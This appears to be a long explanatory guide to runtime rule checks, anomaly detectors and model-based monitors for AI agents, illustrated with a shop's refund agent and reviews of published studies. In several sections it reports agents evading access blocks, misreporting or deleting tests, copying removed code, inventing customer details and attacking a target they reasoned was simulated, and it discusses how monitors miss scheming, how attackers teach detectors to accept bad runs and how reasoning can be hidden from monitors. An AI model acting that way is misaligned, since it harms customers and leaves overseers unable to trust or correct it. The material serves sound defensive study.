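The agent can still depart from its plan, so Soteria uses a monitor to check each call against the trace. The monitor evaluates the rules without a solver and adds very little delay. It is essential because agents with plans alone broke rules 12 times in 50 airline tasks using GPT-5.4-mini and 22 times using Gemini 3 Flash.

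He and colleagues tested the full system on 207 tasks with four models and found no breaches of its 98 rules. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the monitor blocks breaches of the same rules the test counts, and the researchers corrected some rules while auditing the results. The completion rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tasks completed without a breach rose from 52% to 88% on airline tasks and from 46.5% to 90.4% on retail tasks.

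Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is less certain with GPT-5.4-mini. Over five repeats of the airline tasks, with only three planning attempts allowed, Soteria completed 50.8% without a breach and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap. On 43 longer jobs with files and terminals, no model using Soteria scored above 18.6%.

Writing the rules took a few hours per set of tasks. Running the system cost about $0.80 per airline task with Opus 4.6, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent. Planning added between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds to a typical customer turn, depending on the model, and between 4.7 and 8 seconds to the slowest turn in a hundred.

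### Stepping in before the violation

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe a system called TRAC that can act some steps before a breach. A labeller, which may be a language model, decides which basic facts are true at each step, such as "the agent issued a refund". A program then updates a temporal-logic formula so that it states what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Start with the shop's duty to confirm refunds:

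G(refund → F confirmation).

After an order lookup, the formula stays as it is. After a refund, it becomes

F confirmation ∧ G(refund → F confirmation),

so the run now owes a confirmation and remains under the original duty. Once the agent confirms, the first part disappears.

TRAC samples several ways the run might continue, applies the formula to each, and estimates the risk as the share that end in a violation. In the experiments it predicted three steps ahead. If the risk is above a threshold, TRAC can respond in one of three ways. It can sample five candidate actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can add a reminder to the model's instructions, stating in ordinary language the part of the formula not yet satisfied. Or it can hand the next step to a model whose only instruction is to respect the rules. A reminder of this kind might get an agent that has forgotten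 the email to send it, although the agent can ignore the reminder.

Alamdari and colleagues tried this in three text-based simulations (delivering packages, cooking and school science), with 40 runs per method. In every combination of model and simulation, at least one of the responses lowered the violation rate, and the agents did about as well at their tasks. No response was best in every combination, so a shop would have to test them on its own agent.

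They also found that small models that only supplied labels to the formula matched or beat much larger models that judged a whole log unaided. In a separate test, smaller models began to lose track of a simple "A, then later B" pattern when the two events were about ten steps apart. Larger models handled that pattern but deteriorated in the same way on a more complex one.

The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the researchers computed the correct answers by running TRAC on perfect labels, so only labelling errors could make its answers wrong. Their proof that TRAC's verdicts are correct also assumes error-free labelling.

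### Does blocking help the agent finish the job?

A shop wants refunds that are both right and properly made. The safe success rate counts these. Over n runs it is

(1/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − vᵢ),

where sᵢ is 1 if run i ends in the right final state and vᵢ is 1 if the run contains a violation. It excludes corrupt successes such as the second kettle run.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of checking on τ-bench with two small open-weight models, in 2,970 runs. In the plain version, the model's calls took effect at once. In the guarded version, the same model also acted as planner and verifier. The verifier read each proposed action along with the policy and could reject it. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway.

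| Model and tasks | Completed: plain | Completed: guarded | Safe success: plain | Safe success: guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. In their retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, yet almost no run succeeded safely.

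They attribute the gap mainly to the agents' failure to find a permitted alternative after a block. Their own data suggest that this failure explains less of the gap than they claim, because the agents did poorly at the tasks whether or not they were blocked. Across all the guarded runs, including those of a version whose verifier didn't have the policy, the success rate was 21.3% for runs with no rejections or tool errors and 18.7% for runs with rejections but no tool errors.

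The verifier also missed many violations. In the retail setting with 94.1% interception, about 72 of the 74 successful runs contained a violation that took effect. Proposals went through after a third rejection in only 28 guarded runs across the whole study, and only one of those runs succeeded. The verifier must therefore have approved the offending action in nearly all of the 72. This is hard to reconcile with the interception rate unless that rate excludes many of the violations the later audit counted.

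The audit mostly found invented customer details. In one plain run, a customer declined to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. A verifier that reads text has trouble telling whether a detail came from the customer, came from a tool or was made up. Sah and colleagues propose that a program should reject any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the trace. For the shop, a simple text search can check that the postcode in the identity call appears in one of the customer's messages.

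Reddy and colleagues got a much better result from checks of that simple kind. They wrote four short programs, called gates, for the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Before a call changes a booking, a gate reads the database and, without using a model, tests one policy rule, such as whether the fare, timing and insurance permit a cancellation. With the gates, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0% of 250 runs, up from 29.6%, and a repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent would complete five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

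The gates raised the score because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error. Blocking a forbidden cancellation kept the final state correct. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy rules out. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16, because the gate relies on the database instead of the customer's claims.

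In the retail tasks, the tools already reject most forbidden calls, and adding similar gates did not help. The agent completed 40 of 64 runs without the gates and 37 with them. That difference could be chance, but a bug in the gates also blocked some corrected attempts.

The two studies also score different things. Reddy and colleagues count a run as successful if the final database is right, so their 42% may include corrupt successes. Scoring can't fully explain the different results, since completion by the same measure hardly changed in the verifier study. Two other differences are more likely reasons. The gates used reliable facts from the database, while the verifier had only text and a small model's judgement. The gates also targeted actions that would themselves have made the final state wrong, whereas an invented postcode can leave it correct, in which case blocking the postcode doesn't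 improve completion. The studies also used different models, and neither varied these factors one at a time.

Zhang, Kweon and Han kept the model and tasks fixed and varied only how strongly a record of the task's state guided or restricted the agent. In simulated procurement projects, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without step-by-step reasoning completed 38% of episodes from the conversation alone and 55% with an accurate checklist. It completed 84% when a program showed it what the record implied at each turn, and 98% when the program also blocked calls that contradicted the record.

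On τ²-bench's airline tasks, their gate raised the same model's success from 39% to 54%. It did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On a third benchmark, the agent has to recognise from free text when it is time to do a task. Enforcing a model's guess about that timing made the smaller agent perform worse than it did with no help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement is worthwhile if failures are frequent and a program can recognise them from recorded state. The airline gates fit that description, but the verifier in the retail tasks doesn't.

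The evidence for all of this is thin. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce agent behaviour, and graded nine main claims on GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High to Very Low. They rated two claims Moderate and seven Very Low, a rating that means further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. They note that the verifier tax comes from a single study and needs independent replication. The airline gates don't replicate it, because they are a different kind of check and were measured with a different score. Still, the practical lesson is that a program should enforce any rule it can check using the database, and the shop can act on that at little risk.

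### Where checks fail

A check can miss a violation when it lacks information about what an action does. In one run that VIGIL missed, the agent called a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between those two steps, but both happened inside the script, so the trace showed only one harmless-looking call. The shop would have the same problem with a "close case" tool that also issues refunds.

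Facts can also go out of date between the check and the action. If a customer opens two chats at once, both checks may show $60 still unrefunded on the order, and both may allow a $60 refund. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the balance and issue the refund in one indivisible step. This is one reason to build a rule like the refund limit into the tool wherever the shop controls it.

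Harm can come from steps that are each permitted. He and colleagues describe an unguarded agent whose customer wanted to cancel an airline booking. The agent upgraded the booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The policy wasn't meant to allow this, but their written rule accepts any earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent could satisfy it by looking up the booking again after the upgrade. A shop's agent might likewise change the email address on an account and then send a gift card to the new address, both of which the policy allows. A rule can forbid the combination, but only after someone has thought of it. And if a fraudster spreads the steps over three conversations, a check that keeps facts from only one run won't detect the combination.

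The delay a check adds depends mostly on how many model calls it makes. A solver's quarter-second delay is hardly noticeable in a chat. Running all of VIGIL afresh before each of 30 actions would add more than two minutes. Prediction can be slower still, because sampling five continuations of three steps each takes 15 extra model calls before a single action, though some can run in parallel. Escalation is the slowest, because the customer waits until a member of staff is free.

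Needless blocking is probably the biggest drawback for a shop where violations are rare. VIGIL flagged 10% of good runs in its test, where nearly half the runs were violations. With only 100 violations in the shop's 100,000 runs, VIGIL would interrupt 9,990 good runs to catch about 96 bad ones at the same rates. Even a check that wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable actions, independently of one another, would interrupt 14% of acceptable 30-action runs.

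False alarms often occur because the translation of a rule leaves out a detail. In one case, the model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged an attempt to move one meeting. The shop can find many such errors with little effort by running a new rule on last month's traces, or by logging its verdicts for a week without blocking anything. A person then reads the cases the rule would have stopped.

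Each rule should have its own record, because an overall figure can hide a rule that is often wrong. When Reddy and colleagues compared their gates' decisions with the correct solutions, all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were right, but 40 of the 42 blocks by the gate for baggage changes were wrong.

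## Detecting unusual behaviour when no rule covers it

An anomaly detector can flag a fraud that no rule covers because nobody has thought of it. It compares each run with a reference set of past traces and flags the runs that differ most. For example, a fraudster might change the email address on an account and then have a gift card sent to the new one. Hardly any honest customer asks for both, so the run looks different from almost all others.

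The method comes from computer security. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes it as treating everything unusual as suspect and worth investigating. People hoped it would catch new kinds of attack, and abuses of legitimate access that are hard to define in a written policy. The shop has both problems, since fraudsters invent new tricks and the agent could misuse its legitimate access to the refund tool.

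### Unusual is not the same as wrong

An anomaly is a departure from the reference set. A run can be an anomaly without being a violation, and the reverse:

| | Acceptable | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | The agent checks a customer's identity and refunds $60 for a broken kettle. | The agent promises a refund by tomorrow, as it has promised thousands of customers, though the bank takes a week. |
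| **Unusual** | A widow wants to return her late husband's coat, and the agent passes her to a person. | The agent changes the email address on an account and sends a gift card to the new one. |

A detector classifies the kettle and the gift card correctly, but it wrongly flags the widow's run and misses the false promise. More data would not help it catch the false promise, because it measures how common a behaviour is and this fault is common. Ordinary testing is a better way to find common faults.

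### From a trace to a score

The shop first chooses the reference runs it will compare new runs with. It could use last month's 100,000 traces, but if the violation rate is 0.1%, they include 100 violations. These do little harm if they are unrelated, because each remains unusual, but 100 copies of one fault can look like an ordinary kind of run. The shop could instead use a smaller set of traces that a person has read.

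A program then turns each trace into a form that it can compare. It may keep only the sequence of tool names, or include the arguments too. It may pass the text through an embedding model, which converts passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. It may also build a graph that links each action to the later actions that used its result. The detector cannot detect differences in information that the program leaves out. For example, the sequence of tool names is the same whether the $60 went to the customer or to a stranger.

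The next step is to measure how far a run is from the reference set. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, represent each run as a list of numbers z and sort the normal runs into 150 clusters with centres c₁, c₂ and so on. A run's score is its squared distance from the nearest centre:

S = minₖ ‖z − cₖ‖².

The detector uses many centres because an agent does many kinds of normal work. With a single centre, it caught about a third fewer faulty runs.

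Suppose each of the shop's runs is described by its number of tool calls and its number of refunds. Delivery questions cluster around (2, 0) and returns around (3, 1), and a run's score is its squared distance from the nearer of these two points. A run with nine tool calls and three refunds is closer to the returns, so it scores 6² + 2² = 40. The kettle refund without an identity check is at (2, 1) and scores only 1. A good return in which the agent looked up the order twice is at (4, 1) and also scores 1. No threshold can separate these last two runs, because the numbers don't record which tools the agent called.

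Finally, the shop sets a threshold. If it can accept false alarms on 1% of normal runs, it picks the score that 99% of the reference runs stay below. Skynet's threshold, set this way, flagged 0.89% of normal runs not used in training. The procedure needs no examples of violations, but without them it can't measure the miss rate, which the shop has to estimate by auditing runs that the detector passed.

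### What existing detectors catch

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds templates from past traces. It gives each tool a level based on how early agents call it in normal runs, and uses the levels to cut traces into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. In a simulated clinic, for example, knee pain and arm pain both lead to the orthopaedics department. The system flags a new run that contains a unit not seen before, or a familiar unit under the wrong conditions, such as foot pain leading to the ear, nose and throat department.

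The test data came from the clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Liu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of abnormal traces caught with the share of flagged traces that are actually abnormal; a perfect score is 1. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis scored 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it scored 0.814 and 0.739. In a trial at a technology company, testers tampered with the sequence of 140 runs, and TraceAegis caught 132 of them. That figure does not account for false alarms.

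TraceAegis did much worse on some other data. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Skynet on public collections of faulty runs. It caught 96.4% of the faulty runs in one collection but only 34.6% in ATBench, while flagging 3.4% of normal runs. Skynet caught 82.7% of the ATBench runs. The runs it missed mostly looked normal, including some in which an attacker had hidden instructions in a tool's output. The normal and faulty runs in this comparison came from different datasets, so a detector could earn part of its score by telling the datasets apart.

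The check needs to be fast if the shop wants a result while the customer is still there. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal runs. The network processes a run step by step, compresses it into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the original steps from them. It rebuilds familiar sequences well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. The network also compares the 128 numbers with a similar summary of the task, to catch a sensible plan for the wrong job. An earlier attempt, which averaged the embeddings of all the steps, never scored above 0.69, because one odd step hardly changes the average.

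Trajectory Guard checked each run in 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while three language models acting as judges took 557 to 735 milliseconds. Its F1 scores were 0.88 and 0.94 on two sets of runs, but the best judge was slightly more accurate. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, which is a concern for a shop whose runs can take 30 steps. It caught 86% and 92% of faulty runs in two outside collections, but those collections contained no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

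A reviewer also wants to know where a run went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to identify the first faulty step. They used 63,484 runs, half of them normal and half copies with an added fault, such as a wrong tool call, a pointless loop or a failure to stop when the job was done. The model's F1 score, averaged over normal and faulty runs, was 81.8%. It identified the faulty step in 53.8% of cases, compared with less than 10% for models of similar size without this training. It may do worse on kinds of fault that were not in its training data.

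When the researchers left simulated household tasks out of the training data, TrajAD detected faults in those tasks almost as well as before (83.1% against 83.8%), but located only 38.3% of the faults, down from 52.5%. The researchers suggest that an agent could go back to the step before the fault and try again. The shop's agent could do this with a draft message, but not with a refund that has already gone out.

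Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared how well detectors work with different information about a run. The data were 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed a tool's input, its output, or both. The measure was the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A graph-based network that used tool names, the length of each response and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments reached 0.640. With embeddings of the arguments and responses instead, it reached 0.917. A standard method based on decision trees reached 0.975 without using the graph.

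How Zavrak divided the data mattered almost as much. When sessions from the same task appeared in both the training and the test data, a detector that didn't use the text scored a misleadingly high 0.898 instead of 0.640, because it could learn which tools went with which task. Attacks that changed only a tool's input were the hardest to detect. In one test, the graph-based network caught 37% of the 57 sessions with this kind of attack, compared with 87% of those where the attacker had changed both input and output. In the shop, an attacker might change a refund call to use a stranger's order number instead of the customer's. The shop's rule that the order must belong to the verified account is a far more reliable defence against this than the detector.

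### What artificial anomalies do to the scores

Real violations are scarce, so researchers create artificial ones. The TraceAegis team gave its agents improper tasks and tampered with the tools' outputs. Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three out-of-place steps into normal runs, and the TrajAD team added a fault to a run and had a language model write the rest. Human reviewers agreed with 96.2% of TrajAD's labels in a sample of 500, which is good evidence that the labels are right but doesn't show that the faults resemble those of a working agent.

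Artificial data can contain accidental clues to which runs were attacked. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined AgentDrift, a collection of artificial runs in which attackers took control of some agents. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of the normal training runs and under 5% of the attacked ones. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.999 on this collection, by the same measure that Zavrak used. It scored 0.520 on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs.

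The other detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better on AgentDojo, scoring between 0.473 and 0.513. The word-frequency detector scored 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, but the test was again too easy, because five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successfully attacked runs and in none of the normal ones. The task is not hopeless, since a language model with written instructions and no training on either collection scored 0.930 on AgentDojo.

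Several of the detectors also relied heavily on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can easily change. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text in each attacked run, a detector that combined tool counts with general features of the run went from catching 77% of attacks to catching 3%. They didn't test whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent.

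A high score on artificial anomalies is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work in the shop. Staff could get better evidence by testing the detector on the shop's own past mistakes, even if there are only a few dozen.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose that a detector misses 10% of violations and flags 2% of acceptable runs. These rates look good, and in a test with 100 violations and 100 acceptable runs, 90 of its 92 flags would be right. In a month at the shop, it sees 100 violations among 100,000 runs:

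- true alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false alarms: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

Only 90 of the 2,088 flags are real, or about 4%. At three minutes a trace, reading the flags takes 104 hours a month.

In general, if π is the violation rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

When violations are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, and the share of flags that are real depends largely on the false alarm rate f. If the shop's detector missed no violations (m = 0), that share would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%. Even Skynet's false alarm rate of 0.89% would produce 889 false alarms a month at the shop.

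Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. Citing studies of operators in industrial plants, he expected most people to stop trusting a system once half of its alarms were false.

Most published tests don't show how many alerts would be false when bad runs are rare. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of detectors for agents and found that anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. *StepShield* (2026) does calculate how often alerts would be correct for a test set in which 8.1% of runs are bad, a rate it calls realistic. If a language-model judge caught 95.4% of bad runs and flagged 5.6% of good ones, about 60% of its alerts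 would be correct. At the shop's rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% would be correct.

The share of flags that are real attacks also depends on the kind of acceptable runs the detector sees. Abbasi and colleagues assumed that 2% of runs were attacks. On that assumption, 11.7% of their combined detector's flags were real when all the other runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% were real when the others were all harmless runs chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. The shop should expect a similar drop in January, when many customers return gifts that someone else ordered.

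### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering the threshold catches more violations and raises more false alarms. The middle row of this table is the detector above, and the rates in the other two are invented to show the pattern:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
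| Middle | 10% | 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Low | 2% | 10% | 98 | 9,990 | 1.0% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 40 more violations and adds about 47 false alarms for each one. Lowering it from middle to low catches eight more and adds 999 false alarms for each, which take about 50 hours to read. That much reading might be worthwhile to catch a leak of home addresses, but not a $5 overpayment.

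Real detectors show the same diminishing returns. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector on customer-service runs from τ²-bench, looking for cases where the agent reported success on a failed task. Flagging 5% of runs caught 51% of these cases. Flagging 10% caught 72%, but half of those flags were false. These figures imply about 69 such cases in 1,000 runs, with about 35 in the first 50 flags and only about 15 in the next 50. The shop's violations are far rarer, so its returns would diminish sooner.

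### Comparing groups of runs

A reviewer can avoid some of this work by looking for patterns that distinguish one group of runs from another. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool for this purpose. A language model summarises each action in general terms, such as "search for a function definition", and an embedding model turns the summaries into points on a map. For each place p on the map, the tool calculates

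Δ(p) = f(p) − average of the other groups' densities at p,

where f(p) is how densely the chosen group's actions cluster there. The reviewer then reads a few actions from the places where Δ is highest.

This method exposed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its makers have removed. The project's history still contained the original code, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, was copying it. After the makers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Across three test collections, following the tool's suggested reading order led to a confirmed case within about four actions on average, compared with between 6 and 91 for a random order.

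Zhong and colleagues stress that a distinctive pattern may be harmless, so a person has to judge it. The method works poorly when a fault occurs in only a few runs, or equally often in every group. It would be most useful to the shop after a change of model. If the new model issues many more refunds as gift cards than the old one did, those refunds would form a visible cluster, and a reviewer could judge hundreds of runs with one decision.

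### When normal behaviour changes

In spring the shop starts selling furniture. The agent gets a new tool for booking a courier, and every furniture return now contains a call that no reference trace has. Traces can also stop matching the references because a new model looks up each order twice, or because an advertisement abroad brings in customers who write in another language. The false alarm rate then rises even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

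Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of new tools by hiding tool names that the detectors had seen in training. As they hid more names, the false alarm rate of a small network that processed the sequence of calls rose from 4.5% to 74%. The network had a special input for unknown tools, but that input was never used in training, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. The network was better than a simple detector that ignored tool names when all the tools were known, but worse once roughly half of the tool calls involved unknown tools.

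Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed the false alarms, keeping their rate between 5% and 7%. The network still became worse at telling attacks from normal runs when all the tools were unknown, and its score fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

A quicker remedy is to reset the threshold so the detector flags the same share of runs as before. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady but doesn't restore the detector's accuracy. In a kind of work the detector hadn't been trained on, where 2% of runs contained attacks, it caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks after such a reset.

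The shop can also retrain the detector on recent traces, but a fault may then count as normal. Suppose an update in March makes the agent issue vouchers to customers who should get card refunds, and this happens in 3,000 of the month's 100,000 runs. The detector flags many of these runs, but nobody reviews them. In April the shop retrains the detector on the March traces. If the detector uses clusters, the voucher runs may now form their own cluster, in which case new ones will score close to zero.

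Even if the 3,000 voucher runs still had the highest scores, flagging the top 1% of the March runs would catch only 1,000 of the voucher runs. The other 2,000 would pass, and so would any other violation that scored below them.

Attackers can exploit this. Axelsson warned that an intruder could gradually teach a detector to treat his activities as normal. In TraceAegis, new data can add to the learned relations between tools but can never remove one. Liu and colleagues intend this to let the model of normal behaviour grow consistently, but it also means that the effect of a bad trace in the reference set can last until someone rebuilds the templates without it.

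The shop could leave flagged runs out of the retraining data unless a person has approved them. If it left them all out, the detector would keep flagging normal furniture returns. As a compromise, a person could read a few runs from each new cluster and accept or reject the whole cluster. The shop should also keep a fixed set of known violations, including the kettle refund without an identity check, and run the detector on them after every retraining. If the detector no longer flags a violation that it used to flag, the new reference set probably includes runs that it shouldn't.

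## Monitoring deployed agents with models and human reviewers

An anomaly detector misses common faults, such as the agent falsely promising a refund by tomorrow. A language model can catch them by reading the trace alongside the shop's policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both use models to monitor their own agents, and people review the cases the models flag as serious.

### From the log to a correction

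The harness has to record whatever the monitor needs. For the shop, that means the customer's messages, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the agent's reasoning if the supplier provides it. It should also record the versions of the model, the instructions and the tools, so that staff can later tell which version of the agent made a mistake.

When a run ends, the monitor receives the trace, the specification and a severity scale:

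| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no problem | The agent checks identity and refunds the kettle. | None |
| 1: minor | The agent gives a confusing answer about a delivery. | The shop counts these each week. |
| 2: moderate | The agent refunds the right person without an identity check. | A person reads the trace within a day. |
| 3: severe | The agent gives one customer's address to another. | Staff get an alert at once and can switch off the agent's tools. |

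The monitor returns a level, the step where the problem occurred, and a one-sentence explanation. The reviewer goes to that step, then confirms or changes the level. Staff repair the harm if they can, look for its cause, and add the case to the test suite.

A monitoring pipeline can miss violations at every stage. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of violations and rates 80% of those highly enough for a person to see them, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the violations he reads. The pipeline then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of all violations. Reporting only the monitor's 90% would imply a miss rate of 10%, when the actual rate is about 35%.

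### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitoring system in the post *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. The monitored agents write and run code for OpenAI's staff, and they can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) gives a detailed account of the post.

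The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning effort. It receives the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, and judges whether the agent did what the user intended and stayed within the company's security and compliance rules. It assigns a severity within 30 minutes after the session ends, and alerts go to two teams of human investigators.

In about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding traces. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims of its own. OpenAI also classified the behaviours it was looking for by how often they occurred:

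| Frequency | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Common (less than 1% of traffic) | Working around restrictions; misreporting what the agent did; hiding doubts from the user |
| Uncommon | Asking for needless confirmations; cheating on the measure of success, for example by altering a test so that it passes |
| Rare but severe | Sending data to unapproved outside services; destructive actions such as deleting cloud storage |
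| Very rare | Obeying instructions hidden in retrieved data; writing instructions meant to manipulate a monitor or grader |
| Seen only in artificial tests | Deliberate underperformance, sabotage and scheming |

In one case, an agent that hit an access error tried several ways to evade the block, including splitting its work into steps that each looked harmless, before it found a permitted solution. The developer's instructions had inadvertently encouraged the evasion. OpenAI revised them after several similar cases, and the behaviour became less frequent but didn't stop.

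OpenAI stated that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. In October 2026, Rein and Kaufman estimated in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by the evaluation group METR, that between about 75% and 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was open to monitoring, counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because they measure different traffic and the later one describes the system on and before 21 July 2026, four months after OpenAI's post. Coverage can also fall without any change to the monitor if staff start running agents in new places.

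### What "none" can mean

The absence of alerts at the highest level could mean that no agent schemed, or that the monitor missed every case. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently estimate the miss rate in real traffic. The absence of alerts still limits how many cases there could have been, and the limit is tighter if the miss rate is lower.

Suppose that N severe runs took place within the monitor's coverage, and that it misses each one independently with probability m. It then raises no alert with probability mᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

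N = ln 0.05 / ln m,

and the largest whole number below this is the most severe runs that a record without alerts leaves plausible:

| Miss rate for severe runs | Most severe runs consistent with no alerts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 28 |
| 99% | 298 |
| 100% | No limit |

If the monitor read 30 million traces, even 298 severe runs would be only about one in 100,000. OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that its coding agents rarely scheme in ways the monitor sometimes recognises, but not evidence about kinds of scheming it never recognises. The assumption of independence may also fail, since an agent that finds one way to look innocent could use it every time.

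The count also depends on the severity scale. If the monitor had rated a scheming agent as moderate, the case would have been among the 1,000 sent to human reviewers, who might have corrected the rating. If it had rated the case as minor, the scheming would probably have gone unnoticed.

Companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different scales. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. These rates are higher than those OpenAI gives for its common categories, but the definitions and sessions differ.

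### Before or after the action takes effect

OpenAI's March system reviewed sessions after they had finished. This allows a monitor to take the outcome into account and spend longer on its analysis without keeping users waiting, but it's too late to prevent harm done during the session.

Responding to a problem can also take much longer than detecting it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), Rein links to OpenAI's report of an agent that had reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

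When the shop should review an action depends on whether it can undo it. If the agent gives a wrong delivery date, a correction an hour later will usually do, but a thief can spend a gift card in minutes. The shop could hold every gift card for half an hour while the monitor reads the trace, and let refunds to the original card go out at once. OpenAI plans to add blocking, particularly where a single step can cause irreversible harm. It expects later review to be useful against slower threats, such as sabotage of its research, because catching an early step can prevent most of the damage.

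A monitor can also read a trace while the run is still going. If it rereads everything after each of 30 steps, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 steps, compared with 30 for a single check at the end. If it rereads after every tenth step, it reads 60 steps. The shop could combine this with an extra check before the agent issues a gift card, and leave fixed rules such as the refund limit to the runtime checks.

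### Actions alone, or the reasoning too

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Some faults are visible only by comparing that reasoning with the final message. One example is OpenAI's category of hiding doubts, in which the agent answers confidently but its reasoning shows that it never verified the answer.

In one of Zhang's sessions, a user asked a coding agent to update some tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then reported with a tick that it had converted the tests. A monitor could have found the deletion in the record of actions, but the agent's reasoning also mentions it, which makes it less likely that the inaccurate report was an innocent mistake.

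An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that the software maintainer it was attacking was a simulated character, and a monitor that accepted this would have judged the attack harmless. The shop's monitor should therefore first judge what the agent did, then use the agent's reasoning as additional evidence.

If a developer penalises a model during training whenever the monitor objects to its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the revealing parts and behave just as badly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade. The shop depends on a supplier to train its model, and it may not receive the full reasoning, since suppliers often provide only a summary or nothing.

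### One run or several linked runs

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time will miss a fraudster who changes an account's email address on Monday and has a refund paid as a gift card on Thursday. To detect the fraud, the monitor has to read both conversations together.

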